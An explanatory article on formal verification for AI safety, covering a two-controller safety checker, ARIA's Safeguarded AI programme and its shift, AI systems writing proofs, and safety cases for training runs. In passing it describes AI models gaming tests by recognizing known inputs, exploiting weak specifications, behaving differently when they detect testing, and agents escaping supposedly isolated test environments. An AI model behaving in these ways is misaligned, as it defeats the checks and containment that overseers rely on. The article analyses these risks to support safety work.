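Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to be approximate and cover short periods at best. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough and describes an arrangement with two controllers. A capable but unproved controller normally runs the system, with a simple, trusted one on standby. Before each step, a checker works out whether the simple controller could still return the system to safety after the next two steps. If not, the simple controller takes over at once.

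The checker only has to detect when recovery is about to become impossible, not prove that the capable controller is safe in the long run. This suits a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers know what a safe state is. Conversation is a poor fit because nobody can take back a sentence that someone has already read.

Ammann accepts this limit and doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots. It is meant for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A superintelligence might well be able to, and the world model would then be wrong in ways its makers could not have anticipated.

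Even a correct proof may not apply to the machine someone is using. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesizer could know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, with no defects or hidden back doors. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular device. This would help, but digital signatures depend on a computational assumption, so users would still rely on that assumption even if the proof did not.

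### A research programme changes direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. The first plan was to show that a leading AI system could do valuable work in safety-critical fields while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a world model and a specification. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

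In November 2025 the agency cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary commercial progress would probably produce most of the abilities the team was to develop.

Ammann, who had become programme director, revised the plan for *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moving the £18 million set aside for that team to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also gave a political reason, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invited applications until 1 July 2026 from teams that wanted to verify the most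 ambitious security-critical systems they could.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The firewall would protect these systems from attackers who use AI, but verifying it would prove nothing about the AI. The programme has therefore partly moved from guarding AI systems to using them to build safer software.

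### AI systems that write proofs

The change makes sense because AI has made formal proofs much cheaper. The original proof of the seL4 kernel took roughly 20 person-years for about 9,000 lines of code, an expense few companies could justify for ordinary software.

Early progress came in mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro report that in 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in a test from the MetaMath library, and that in 2022 a system from Meta reached 82.6 percent.

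For software, a common test uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write code and a specification, and often have to add hints before the verifier can prove that the code meets the specification. In 2024 Chloe Loughridge and colleagues removed the hints from more than 750 programs and asked language models to restore them. The best model succeeded on 68 percent. About a year later, the best result was 96 percent.

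Writing both the program and the proof is harder. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a collection of 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. The problems differ between languages, so these figures aren't a direct comparison of the languages, and later models have probably done better. Most of the programs are much smaller than an operating system.

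A wrong proof does no harm here, because the checker rejects it and the AI can try again. Dalrymple expects such a checker to be harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover all cases. An AI that has to pass ten tests can write a program that recognizes those ten inputs and returns the expected answers, but that program won't satisfy a specification that covers every input.

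The model can still exploit a weak specification. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program but specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is very short. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. This omission is easy to notice, but the specification for an operating system or an AI assistant may run to thousands of lines, and an omission there may go unnoticed.

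Models can help write specifications, but they can't determine what people want. In VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model wrote a specification that was both correct and complete for only about half of the tasks, even though each task came with a plain-English description. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann therefore wants tools that show people surprising consequences of what they have written, such as the empty list, before they approve it.

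People will have to decide what a great deal of software should do. Ammann mentions that Claude Opus 4.6, without human help, rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. A team that receives that much new code every day can hand the proofs to machines, but it still has to make this decision for each program.

### Safety cases

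Nobody can prove that a whole AI system is safe, so developers and regulators have borrowed a looser kind of argument, the safety case, from other industries. A safety case uses structured argument and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write them. The argument starts from a main claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company", and divides it into smaller claims until each one depends on evidence or a premise that reviewers can examine.

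A formal proof can support one branch of the argument while tests or inspections support others. A safety case for training a capable model might have premises like these:

| Premise | Kind | Evidence that reviewers could request |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach computers outside its test network | Physical | Attempts by an independent team to break out |
| Staff will stop the run when a monitor raises an alarm | Trust | Results of unannounced drills |
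| The alarm conditions cover every action that could do serious harm | Specification | A search for harmful actions that raise no alarm |
| The checker accepted only valid proofs about the monitor | Foundational | Agreement from a second checker by different authors |
| Nobody can forge the signatures on approved software | Computational | An expert review of the signature scheme |

Listing the premises lets reviewers estimate how likely each one is to fail and combine the probabilities.

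Test results in a safety case often support less than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of passing that test. Engineers would need a test of about three million miles without a failure to reduce such a car's chance of passing to 5 percent. Even then, the result applies only to similar roads and traffic, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently afterwards.

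The premise that a system is isolated is one of the easiest to state, and many other claims depend on it. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached external systems from tests they had believed were isolated, so the premise was false in those tests.

Tests of dangerous abilities make this premise hard to check. Developers isolate the model during these tests because they don't yet know what it can do, and one thing they are testing is whether it can escape. If it can, the test may cause the harm it was meant to predict. Evidence that the isolation works therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as from human attackers or weaker models that try to breach it first. Their failure, like failed attempts to break a code, is only limited evidence about what a more capable model could do.
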